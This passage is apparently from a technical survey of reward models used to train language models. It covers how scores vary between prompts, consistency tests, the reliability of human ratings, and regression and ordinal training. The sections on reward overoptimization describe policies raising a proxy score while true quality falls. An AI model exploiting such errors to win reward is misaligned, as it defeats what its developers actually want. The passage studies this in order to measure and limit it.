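Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that there are two reasons why the offsets are so predictable, even though the training loss doesn't constrain them. First, preference datasets contain many prompts with only a few responses each, so a network may generalize best by using one scale for all of them. Second, some responses, such as refusals, may lose their comparisons on any prompt, which gives different prompts a shared point of comparison.

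Predictable offsets don't have to track quality. If a model scored every coding answer 5 points higher than every poem, its offsets would be predictable, but its scores would be useless for comparing code with poems. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used their predictions for routing, which means sending each prompt to the language model with the best expected score for its cost. This worked better than choosing the model with the best average in each category. But routing compares models on the same prompt, so the offset cancels, and the result doesn't show that scores are comparable between prompts.

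### When an offset attaches to a format

An offset is harmless within a prompt only if it depends on the prompt alone. *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the offsets reward models learn often depend on the response's format too. In many preference datasets, every response has the format that the prompt asks for, so a request for a tech article comes only with tech articles. A model that learns a high offset for such requests may therefore attach it partly to the format. The training loss doesn't penalize this, because both responses in each pair have the same format.

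In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a tech article on the subject higher (−3.01) than an actual advertisement (−3.15), even though the article was in the wrong format. Reinforcement learning with these scores would push the policy toward writing tech articles whatever the user requested.

Wang and colleagues add a second output to the reward model, which reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and learns to predict the average score of that prompt's responses. The extra term in the loss is

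$$\big(r(x,y_c) - C(x)\big)^2 + \big(r(x,y_r) - C(x)\big)^2$$

where $C(x)$ is the new output, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses. Before reinforcement learning they subtract $C(x)$ from the score. A reward model trained this way put the advertisement first, at −4.19 against −5.76. The subtraction can't be the reason, because $C(x)$ is only a prompt offset. The new order must come from training with the extra term, which pulls all the scores for a prompt toward a common value.

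That pull also shrinks the gaps between good and bad responses, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it reduces accuracy. On a reward-model benchmark, accuracy on chat questions fell from 90 to 74 percent. A policy trained with the corrected scores did better on a reading-comprehension test but slightly worse on MT-Bench, a conversation test, where its average fell from 3.09 to 2.98. The method worked best when combined with a correction for response length, which raised the MT-Bench average to 3.67. Most of the evidence for the format bias comes from a dataset that Wang and colleagues built to expose it, so it is hard to judge how common the bias is elsewhere.

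Subtracting $C(x)$ is similar to reference centering because both remove a prompt's average score. It may stabilize reinforcement learning, in which rewards for different prompts enter the same update. The HelpSteer results suggest that the corrected scores would be worse than the uncorrected ones for filtering a pool.

Scores also have a part that depends only on the response. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from a reward model's training data and replaced their prompt with others from the dataset. The score gaps stayed centered on their original values. If a detailed answer scores 3 points higher than a vague one under its own prompt, and about as much higher under unrelated prompts, the gap can't come from how well it answers the question.

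Mao and colleagues split each score into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the response, and a prompt-related part, which depends on both. Let $g(x)$ be the score gap between two responses when they appear under prompt $x$. The prompt-free gap $g_0$ is the number that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(g(x) - g_0)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The average is taken over prompts, with more weight on those more likely to produce these two responses. After subtracting $g_0$, the model has no preference between the responses on average without the prompt. Suppose the gap is 3 under the original prompt and 2 and 1 under two others, all with equal weight. Then $g_0$ is 2, and only 1 of the original 3 points depends on the prompt. The derivation requires that the preference left after the split carry no prompt-free information, as measured by mutual information, which is how much one variable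 reveals about another. In practice, a simple numerical search finds $g_0$ without a second reward model.

Mao and colleagues then trained reward models on pairs with small prompt-free gaps first and the others later. They report better accuracy and policies than with standard training. A large prompt-free gap isn't always a mistake, since a response full of spelling errors is worse under almost any prompt.

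Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also found that attaching a wrong prompt lowers a response's score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average in the six models. The gap between two responses can still stay almost the same, because a wrong prompt can lower both scores by a similar amount.

### Training on each prompt's average rating

Reference centering adjusts the scores of a finished model. To test whether training can make scores more comparable between prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings in three ways. All three used the same 5,239 prompts and penalized score gaps that differed from the rating gaps. The first also pulled each prompt's average score toward its average rating. The second did the same but shuffled the average ratings between prompts, so a prompt about careers might get the average rating of a prompt for a bear story. The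 third did not use the averages. The shuffled version checks whether any target for the average would help, even a wrong one.

They trained each version five times at two sizes and tested it on 1,123 new prompts, again keeping 30 percent of the responses. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.85.

| Parameters | Target for each prompt's average | Average rating of the selected set | Pairwise accuracy |
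|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | correct | 3.35 | 75.3% |
| 1.7 billion | shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% |
| 1.7 billion | none | 3.23 | 76.1% |
| 0.6 billion | correct | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| 0.6 billion | shuffled | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| 0.6 billion | none | 3.20 | 74.2% |

The models with the correct averages selected the best set at both sizes and in all five runs. The models without averages had the highest pairwise accuracy, but their selected sets were about 0.1 points worse. A developer who chose between these models by pairwise accuracy would therefore pick the wrong one for filtering. Because the accuracy differences are under one percentage point, it is safer to conclude that pairwise accuracy does not reflect the advantage than that higher accuracy makes filtering worse.

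A comparison with Bradley-Terry training shows the same thing more clearly. In a separate experiment on HelpSteer2 pairs, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with correct averages and one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss were about equally good at picking the best of four responses, with a difference of 0.02 rating points that could easily be chance. When each model filtered the whole pool, the set selected by the Bradley-Terry model was 0.18 points worse. Average ratings helped even though HelpSteer2 ratings barely vary systematically between prompts, probably because a pair's average still gives the network information about how good those two responses are.

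The measure a developer uses to choose among finished models matters less. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared nine scorers and chose one by the set of responses it selected on half of the prompts rather than by its pairwise accuracy. This raised the average rating on the other half by only 0.04 points. The gain disappeared when they left out the 57 prompts whose four responses all have the same rating.

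### Good agreement overall, poor choices within a prompt

A developer could instead measure how well scores agree with quality labels across a whole dataset. This has the opposite weakness, because a scorer can agree well overall and still choose badly between responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found this in GPT-5, a general language model prompted to act as a judge. GPT-5 graded four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the grades with the dataset's quality labels.

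Across all responses the correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept. After subtracting each prompt's average from both grades and labels, it was 0.27. Landesberg then measured how much of the possible gain the judge achieves in best-of-4 selection:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of the best responses} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

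The recovery was only 21 percent, and the judge found the best response for 32 percent of prompts.

The overall correlation is high because most of the variation is between prompts: 74 percent for the grades and 81 percent for the labels. Given these shares, differences between prompts contribute about 0.41 of the 0.47 correlation, and differences within prompts contribute about 0.06. Agreement about which prompts have good responses is useful for filtering, but not for choosing among four responses to the same prompt.

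Ties made the choices worse. The judge used only about 20 grades and gave two responses to the same prompt the same grade 67 percent of the time. When Landesberg asked the same judge to compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60 to 4 percent on a matched set of pairs, and recovery rose from 21 to 61 percent. Choosing between two responses is easier than choosing among four, and the set included some pairs with a deliberately bad response, so best-of-4 selection may improve less. Reward models rarely produce ties because their scores aren't limited to round numbers. Direct comparison, however, gives no score to use across prompts.

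### Cut-offs and training data

Many developers keep responses that score above a fixed cut-off rather than keeping a fixed fraction. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took the score that keeps 30 percent of responses on one half of HelpSteer. The same cut-off kept 26 to 35 percent of the other half and, for five of the six models, 46 to 60 percent of HelpSteer2. Some of that increase could reflect better responses in HelpSteer2, but a developer who expects a cut-off to keep the same share of a new dataset could be off by a factor of two. A cut-off chosen to limit the share of unhelpful responses transferred somewhat better. For four of the six models, the share of selected responses with a rating below 2 stayed within five percentage points of its original value.

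A higher average rating also doesn't guarantee better training data. A filter that works across prompts can raise the average by keeping responses to easy prompts. In the IFEval pool, all six responses pass the check for 218 of the 541 prompts. Those prompts supply 1,308 passing responses, more than the 974 that the filter keeps, so the filtered set could get a perfect score without including any difficult instructions. A model might learn little from such a set, and whole topics could disappear from the data.

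Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained language models on filtered data but found no benefit. They selected 30 percent of a training pool by raw scores and 30 percent by centered scores, and the two sets shared a little under half of their responses. The models trained on either set won 50 to 51 percent of comparisons against the model they started from, and neither did measurably better than the other. The test couldn't have detected a small difference. Two language models judged the comparisons. When the order of the responses was swapped, one judge gave a consistent verdict on about a quarter of the prompts and the other on about a tenth.

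## How closely scores follow human judgments of quality

Reward scores follow human ratings well enough to separate good responses from bad ones, but much less closely when the responses are about equally good. Some of the mismatch comes from people, who often rate the same response differently on different occasions. Optimizing for the score increases the mismatch, because a response can rank highest due to an error in its score as well as its quality.

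### A consistency test from 2023

In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reward model gives a response a lower score when it answers the wrong question. They paired prompts that look alike but need different answers. One prompt asks for the three primary colors in subtractive color models (cyan, magenta and yellow), and its partner asks for those in additive models (red, green and blue).

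Call the two prompts $x_A$ and $x_B$, and their good responses $y_A$ and $y_B$. Response consistency is the share of cases in which the right response beats the wrong one under the same prompt:

$$r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_A, y_B)$$

Instruction consistency is the share in which a response scores higher under its own prompt than under the other:

$$r(x_A, y_A) > r(x_B, y_A)$$

Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets, covering question answering, translation, summarization and paraphrasing. They started from LLaMA-7B, a language model from early 2023. The table shows percentages averaged over the four datasets. The human figures come from a majority vote by three of the paper's authors on 100 cases.

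| Reward model | Response consistency | Instruction consistency | Accuracy on ordinary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 53.6 | 49.4 | 75.6 |
| With two remedies | 57.3 | 54.1 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the test's format | 64.2 | 62.9 | 76.6 |
| People | 82.8 | 81.7 | – |

Guessing gives 50 percent, so the standard models barely distinguished between the two prompts. This is expected for instruction consistency, because that comparison depends on the two prompts' offsets. The 53.6 percent on response consistency is a real failure, since offsets don't affect that comparison. Ordinary preference pairs rarely contain a good answer to a different question, so a model can do well on them by scoring generally good answers higher.

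Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that more recent reward models give a response a lower score when it is paired with the wrong prompt. However, an unrelated prompt is easier to detect than a nearly identical one.

For two of the datasets, Shen and colleagues also plotted scores against human quality ratings. Scores generally rose with the ratings, but they varied more among responses that people had rated about the same. A test set full of clearly good and clearly bad responses will therefore make a reward model look better at finer distinctions than it is.

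The first of the two remedies, ConvexDA, changes the training data. For each preference pair, Shen and colleagues generated five versions with some words swapped for synonyms and plotted them on a two-dimensional map of meaning. They then trained on a version at the outer edge of the group instead of the original pair, which varies the wording without adding training examples.

The second, RewardFusion, changes the scoring. It finds training examples that are almost identical to the new response and averages their scores with the response's own:

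$$r_{\text{fusion}} = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, r_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of each response and $s_i$ is its similarity to the new response, which has a similarity of 1 to itself. If the new response scores 1 and two near-copies with a similarity of 0.96 score 3 and 2, the fused score is about 2. Together the remedies raised consistency by about four points, but the models remained far less consistent than people.

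Shen and colleagues tested how a more consistent reward model affects the language model trained with it. They trained one policy with the reward model they had fine-tuned on the test's format and another with the standard model. (An appendix names ConvexDA instead, so it isn't entirely clear which change produced the results.) People then judged both policies' answers to 500 questions from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Average usefulness was 57.8 percent with the more consistent reward model and 50.9 percent with the standard one, while relevance and factual accuracy hardly changed. On ordinary Stack Exchange pairs, the two reward models' accuracies were 67.9 and 67.3 percent, so pairwise accuracy barely reflected the difference in usefulness.

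### When several answers are about equally good

Distinguishing between good responses matters most for open-ended prompts, such as "Write a metaphor about time", which have many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 15 responses to each of 50 such prompts and collected 25 human ratings of each response, from 1 to 5. They compared the average ratings with scores from six reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench.

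Reward-model scores correlated less strongly with human ratings than in the full set when responses had similar average ratings or were the ones people disagreed about most. In both cases, the gap between two responses' scores also matched people's preferences between them less closely. Language models prompted as judges showed the same pattern.

Part of this drop would occur even if the scores were equally accurate for all responses. Suppose each score is the response's average human rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the average ratings also have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation with the scores is 0.71. Among responses whose average ratings vary half as much, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the errors are no larger. The same effect can lower the correlation for disputed responses, because ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5 average about 3, so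 the averages for these responses differ little.

The results therefore show that reward models' mistakes are large compared with the differences between good responses, which are all a developer can use to choose among those responses. They don't show that the mistakes are bigger when responses are close or disputed.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues argue that these mistakes also affect language models trained on the scores. If people like two metaphors equally but one scores higher, reinforcement learning favors that one, which could make a model's answers less varied. When 25 language models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most fell into two groups, built around "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". But the researchers didn't trace this similarity to reward models, and shared training data could also explain it.

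### Rankings under a paraphrase

The ranking of responses should stay the same when a user rewords a request. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested this with 1,097 sets of four responses that answer the same basic question in different styles. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that the response's style suits better than the other three styles do. In one set about armed robbery, the terse, formal response fits a request for a precise legal definition, and the long, casual one fits a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

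The benchmark measures how often the suitable response ranks above a single alternative (pairwise accuracy) and how often it ranks above all three alternatives (best-of-4 accuracy). Consistency is the share of cases in which all three wordings of a prompt produce the same ranking of all four responses.

| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
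| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to rank all four | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to rate each one | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |
| Random ranking | 50% | 25% | 0.2% |

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and the other two are much larger general language models. The reward model was as accurate as the better of them and far more consistent, but its ranking still changed with the wording in 42 percent of cases. That figure includes cases where only the two worst responses swapped places, so the top choice changed less often.

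Consistent rankings can also be inaccurate. Zhou and Li tested two language models trained directly on preference pairs, scoring each response by the probability the model assigned it. The models' rankings were 56 and 59 percent consistent, about the same as the reward model's, but their pairwise accuracy was only 54 to 55 percent.

The benchmark measures how well scores follow a request for a particular style, which is only one part of quality. Language models wrote the responses, the tailored prompts and the paraphrases, and Zhou and Li checked a random fifth of the sets by hand. People's preferences among these responses might differ.

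### How much agreement unstable ratings allow

A reward model can't match human ratings perfectly, because people sometimes give different ratings to nearly the same thing. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots. In 20 percent of these pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

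Wording also affects people's ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that differ only in wording. In 17 percent of 281 comparisons, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request worded differently.

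Ghafouri and colleagues suggest several reasons for these differences. People may have no opinion, as with the greeting. They may form one on the spot, based on whatever comes to mind. One person rated a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. People may also not have read carefully. Among 44 PRISM cases in which someone rated identical content at least 15 points apart, Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 57 percent to having no opinion and 32 percent to opinions formed on the spot. These percentages cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't measure how common either problem is among all ratings.

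Random inconsistency limits the agreement that any score can reach. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two independent ratings of the same responses, which psychologists call reliability. If a score tracked people's underlying opinion perfectly and the ratings differed from it only by random error, the score's correlation with the average of $k$ ratings would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

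If a single human rating has a reliability of 0.4, the highest correlation that reward-model scores can be expected to reach is 0.63 with single ratings and 0.97 with averages of 25. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore fairly good if each response has one rating, as in HelpSteer, but poor if each has 25, as in the open-ended responses that Jiang, Chai and colleagues studied.

Pairwise accuracy has a similar limit. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time. If people split the same way on every pair, that rate implies that about 84 percent choose the more popular response, so a perfect reward model would match a single labeler's choice that often. If people agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, a perfect model would match only 73 percent of choices. On data like this, a reward model with an accuracy in the seventies may be close to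 the limit.

Collecting more ratings reduces random error but doesn't remove a bias that many raters share. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Some of this difference may come from the scale, because a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. A reward model could match the average rating closely and still inherit any bias in it.

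One objection is that the Bradley-Terry model already allows for inconsistent choices by treating them as weak preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the variation reflects real considerations on both sides. But an even split gives a score gap of zero whether people find two responses equally good or have no opinion about them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent annotations improves reward models.

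### How true quality changes during optimization

The tests so far used responses that were not selected for high scores. Training a policy on the scores changes which responses the reward model evaluates, and measuring the effect on quality would require new human ratings at every stage of training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of collecting human judgments by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on comparisons of responses labeled by the gold model. They then optimized responses for the proxy's score and used the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

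They related the gold score to how far the optimized policy $\pi$ had moved from the original policy $\pi_0$. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the log ratio that also appears in Ouyang and colleagues' penalty. Gao and colleagues used its square root:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

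For best-of-n selection the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the distance grows slowly. It is about 1.4 for the best of 16 responses and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. The change in the gold score, $R$, follows a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how quickly they diminish. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which change smoothly with the size of the proxy reward model.

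Both curves rise, peak and then fall. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the gold score peaks at a distance of 2.7, after rising by 1.4. At a distance of 7.4, the whole gain is gone, even though the proxy score has increased. With best-of-n selection, the gain disappears at twice the peak distance.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at the same distance but didn't measurably improve the gold score. A penalty can still keep the policy from moving too far, but so can stopping training earlier. Larger policies started out better and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at about the same distance, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

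The same curve also fits results from methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits how often GPT-4 preferred such a model's answers to reference answers, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

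Developers can calculate the peak from the formula only after measuring $\alpha$ and $\beta$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the size of the preference dataset but found no explicit law for its effect. Developers therefore can't use their results to calculate how much optimization a given dataset will support.

### Why the highest scores contain the most error

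A simple model shows how selection favors errors. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, write the score as the true reward plus an independent error:

$$r = r^* + z$$

Suppose both parts follow normal distributions with a mean of zero, and let $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma$ be the standard deviations of $r^*$ and $z$. Among responses with a score of $c$, the average true reward is then

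$$\mathbb{E}[r^* \mid r = c] = c \cdot \frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If true reward and error vary equally, half of a high score is error on average, so responses that score 4 have an average true reward of 2. Errors average zero across all responses, but choosing the highest score favors responses with positive errors. If both standard deviations are 1, the highest-scoring of 16 responses scores 2.5 on average, of which 1.25 is true reward and 1.25 is error.

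The same assumptions relate this fraction to pairwise accuracy. Wen and colleagues calculate the relationship numerically, but it also has an exact formula. If $A$ is the reward model's accuracy on random pairs, the share of a high score that reflects true reward is $\cos^2(\pi(1-A))$, where $\pi$ is the constant 3.14…, not a policy.

| Pairwise accuracy | Share of a high score that reflects true reward |
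|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

Accuracy here means agreement with the true reward, so accuracy measured on inconsistent human choices doesn't fit directly into this table.

Under these assumptions, true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. A fall requires a different kind of error, such as one that is rare but very large. Suppose one response in a thousand has a feature that adds 10 points to its score, although its true quality is average. Among 16 responses, the chance that at least one has the feature is less than 2 percent, and the selected response has an average true reward of about 1.2. Among 1,000 responses, the chance is 63 percent, and a response with the feature is almost always selected if there is one, so the average drops to about 0.8. Among 10,000, at least one response is nearly certain to have the feature,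 and the average is close to zero. Reinforcement learning can cause the same drop with fewer samples, because each time the policy produces the feature, training makes it more likely to do so again.

### What pairwise accuracy predicts about training

A developer would like to know before training how much a reward model will improve the policy. To test whether accuracy predicts this, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold standard, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy achieved:

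$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the original policy, and the other two policies are optimized for the proxy's score and for the gold score. A value of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the gold model would have.

Accuracy predicted this value moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n selection from 1,280 responses per prompt and 0.61 for reinforcement learning with PPO. The lower correlation for PPO agrees with Malik and colleagues' finding that accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n selection much better than those of reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different results.

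As the number of responses grew, the gold score hardly fell for any proxy when the gold model was trained on the original labels, but it fell noticeably for almost all of them when 15 percent of those labels were reversed before training. The proxies' accuracy was similar in both cases. Independent random error can explain the first result, but the second suggests another kind of error that accuracy doesn't reveal.

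All ten models started from the same language model and used the same preference data, so they may share errors that people don't make, and a comparison with human judgments could show a steeper decline. When Wen and colleagues instead gave the reward models different amounts of the training data, accuracy became a weaker predictor even for best-of-n selection.

Using five responses per prompt instead of two improved the prediction slightly, raising the rank correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n selection and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Matching the test prompts to the task also helped for best-of-n selection, but not for PPO. With best-of-n selection, accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on math, while accuracy on other kinds of prompt reached at most 0.34. Calibration error was a very weak predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06, so a reward model whose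 score gaps give accurate probabilities isn't necessarily a good one to train on.

The quality of the test responses also mattered. For best-of-n selection, the most informative pairs combined a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, they combined a very good response with a middling one, probably because PPO optimizes the policy further and most of its later responses are already good. A developer who plans to use reinforcement learning should therefore test the reward model on pairs in which both responses are at least decent, even though human ratings of such pairs are less reliable, so each pair needs more raters.

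## Training a score to mark a level of quality

Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the prompt offset, so a threshold on a comparison-trained score has no fixed meaning. Developers can give the threshold a meaning, at least for data like the training data, by training on labels that describe a level of quality. Some use annotators' ratings or users' reactions, and others let annotators reject every response to a prompt. Most published tests don't show whether a threshold keeps its meaning on new prompts and new kinds of task.

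### Regression on human ratings

A regression reward model learns to match annotators' ratings by minimizing the squared difference between score and rating. This loss is lowest when each score equals the average rating of the responses the model can't tell apart. If training succeeds, responses that score 3 have an average rating of 3, although individual ratings vary. A model that doesn't detect an invented statistic in a career answer gives that answer the same score as an otherwise similar honest one, somewhere between their ratings.

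Averaging also pulls scores toward the average rating. Suppose ratings from 0 to 4 average 2.8 and the model accounts for half of their variation. Responses that annotators rate 4 then score about 3.4 on average, so a threshold of 3.5 would reject many of them.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared regression with Bradley-Terry training on the same prompts and responses. Three to five annotators rated both responses to each prompt for helpfulness, from 0 (not helpful) through 3 (mostly helpful) to 4 (perfectly helpful). They then chose the better response and recorded whether it was slightly better, better or much better. All the reward models started from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

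| Training | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Regression, then weighted Bradley-Terry | 93.7% |

The weighted version multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on how much better the annotators found the chosen response. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that ratings and comparisons work about equally well if the loss uses all the information in the labels. The difference between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to favor either, especially since they used RewardBench accuracy to pick the final version of each model. RewardBench accuracy also can't show which method gives a more meaningful score level.

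The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained this model further on comparisons and then amplified the resulting changes to its parameters. This gave them their most accurate reward model, at 94.1 percent, but its scores no longer marked a level of quality. They ran from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, and a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse one of its pair.

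Wang, Bukharin and colleagues call regression scores well calibrated because they stay within the range of the ratings and each rating has a description. That is a weaker property than calibration, since a model that gave every response a 3 would also stay within the range.

Ratings are also coarser than comparisons. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases. A developer who needs both a threshold and a fine ranking may therefore want one model trained on ratings to decide which responses pass and another trained on comparisons to rank those that do.

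Wang, Bukharin and colleagues recommend regression models for filtering responses with a fixed threshold, but they didn't test such a threshold. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski applied thresholds from one dataset to a second. The share of responses kept rose sharply for at least two of their three models trained on ratings, although better responses in the second dataset could explain part of the rise.

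Making a score mark the same level of quality is also difficult on new kinds of task. A legal answer and a story must do different things to count as "mostly helpful," and a model trained by regression learns only how annotators applied that phrase to the tasks in the training data.

### A probability for each grade

Regression treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, though annotators may not consider them equal. Ordinal methods learn from the order of the grades without assuming equal steps. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces one such method, the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, which assigns a probability to each grade from 1 to 9.

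The model is an ordinary language model with its word-prediction layer left on. It receives the prompt, the response and a set of grading criteria, along with a note that grades 1 to 3 mean bad, 4 to 6 normal and 7 to 9 good. The text ends with "Score:", and the model's probabilities for the nine digits, rescaled to sum to 1, become the probabilities of the grades. The reward score is their weighted average:

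$$r(x,y) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} s \, p(s \mid x,y)$$

If the model gives grade 5 a probability of 0.2, grade 7 a probability of 0.5 and grade 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is their weighted average, 6.9. Taking this average again assumes equal steps between grades. It also loses information about uncertainty that the full distribution can show. If the model gives grades 2 and 8 a probability of 0.5 each, the score is 5, the same as if it gave grade 5 a probability of 1.

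In its basic form the model trains on comparisons. The probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected response $y_r$ is the probability that it gets the higher grade:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sum_{s_c > s_r} p(s_c \mid x, y_c)\, p(s_r \mid x, y_r)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Limiting the scale to nine grades doesn't determine the level of the scores, because the loss is zero whether the chosen and rejected responses are certain to get 9 and 8 or 2 and 1. The loss also pushes every chosen response toward 9 and every rejected one toward 1, even if both are poor. Only the language model's own ability to interpret the grading instructions counteracts this.

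Region Flooding Tuning adds labels for the level. Each response now has a label of good, normal or bad. If the chosen response is good and the rejected one normal, a simple version of the method counts only the cases in which both grades fall in the right region:

$$P = P(s_c \in \{7,8,9\}) \times P(s_r \in \{4,5,6\})$$

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the product is 0.56 and the loss is 0.58. Grades of 2 and 1 would now have an infinite loss. But this loss is the same whether the chosen response gets a 7 or a 9, so the gap between the two responses stops growing once both are in the right region. The method therefore extends, or "floods", the set of grade combinations that count, so that training widens the gap again. Pairs without quality labels can still use the original loss, so a developer only has to label part of the data.

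For general data, GPT-4o graded each response on qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and the researchers converted its average grade into one of the three labels. They changed the label to "bad" when a math or coding answer was wrong. On other tasks, a score in the top region mostly means GPT-4o would approve of the response.

To test the score level, experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses. Without quality labels, a 32-billion-parameter model generally scored the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5. With Region Flooding Tuning, the good responses scored between 7 and 9 and the bad ones between 1 and 3. This is encouraging, but the test is small and easy. Even if none of the 100 bad responses had scored above 7, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 3 percent. The test also leaves out mediocre responses, which are the hardest to sort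 with a threshold.

A second test used RewardBench responses with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. Region Flooding Tuning reduced the expected calibration error for the three quality levels from 10.6 to 5.2 percent. Because GPT-4o helped label both the training and test data, some of this improvement may reflect closer agreement with GPT-4o rather than with people.

The effect on ranking was mixed. The 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 91.3 to 88.9 percent on RewardBench but rose from 66.1 to 67.3 percent on a benchmark of answers that can be checked for correctness. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o's labels are less reliable for tasks without a checkable answer.

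They also trained a version with grades from 0 to 9 in which 6 meant good instead of normal. Although this changed what a score of 6 meant, average accuracy over four ranking benchmarks was almost the same, at 73.8 percent compared with 73.9 for the original.

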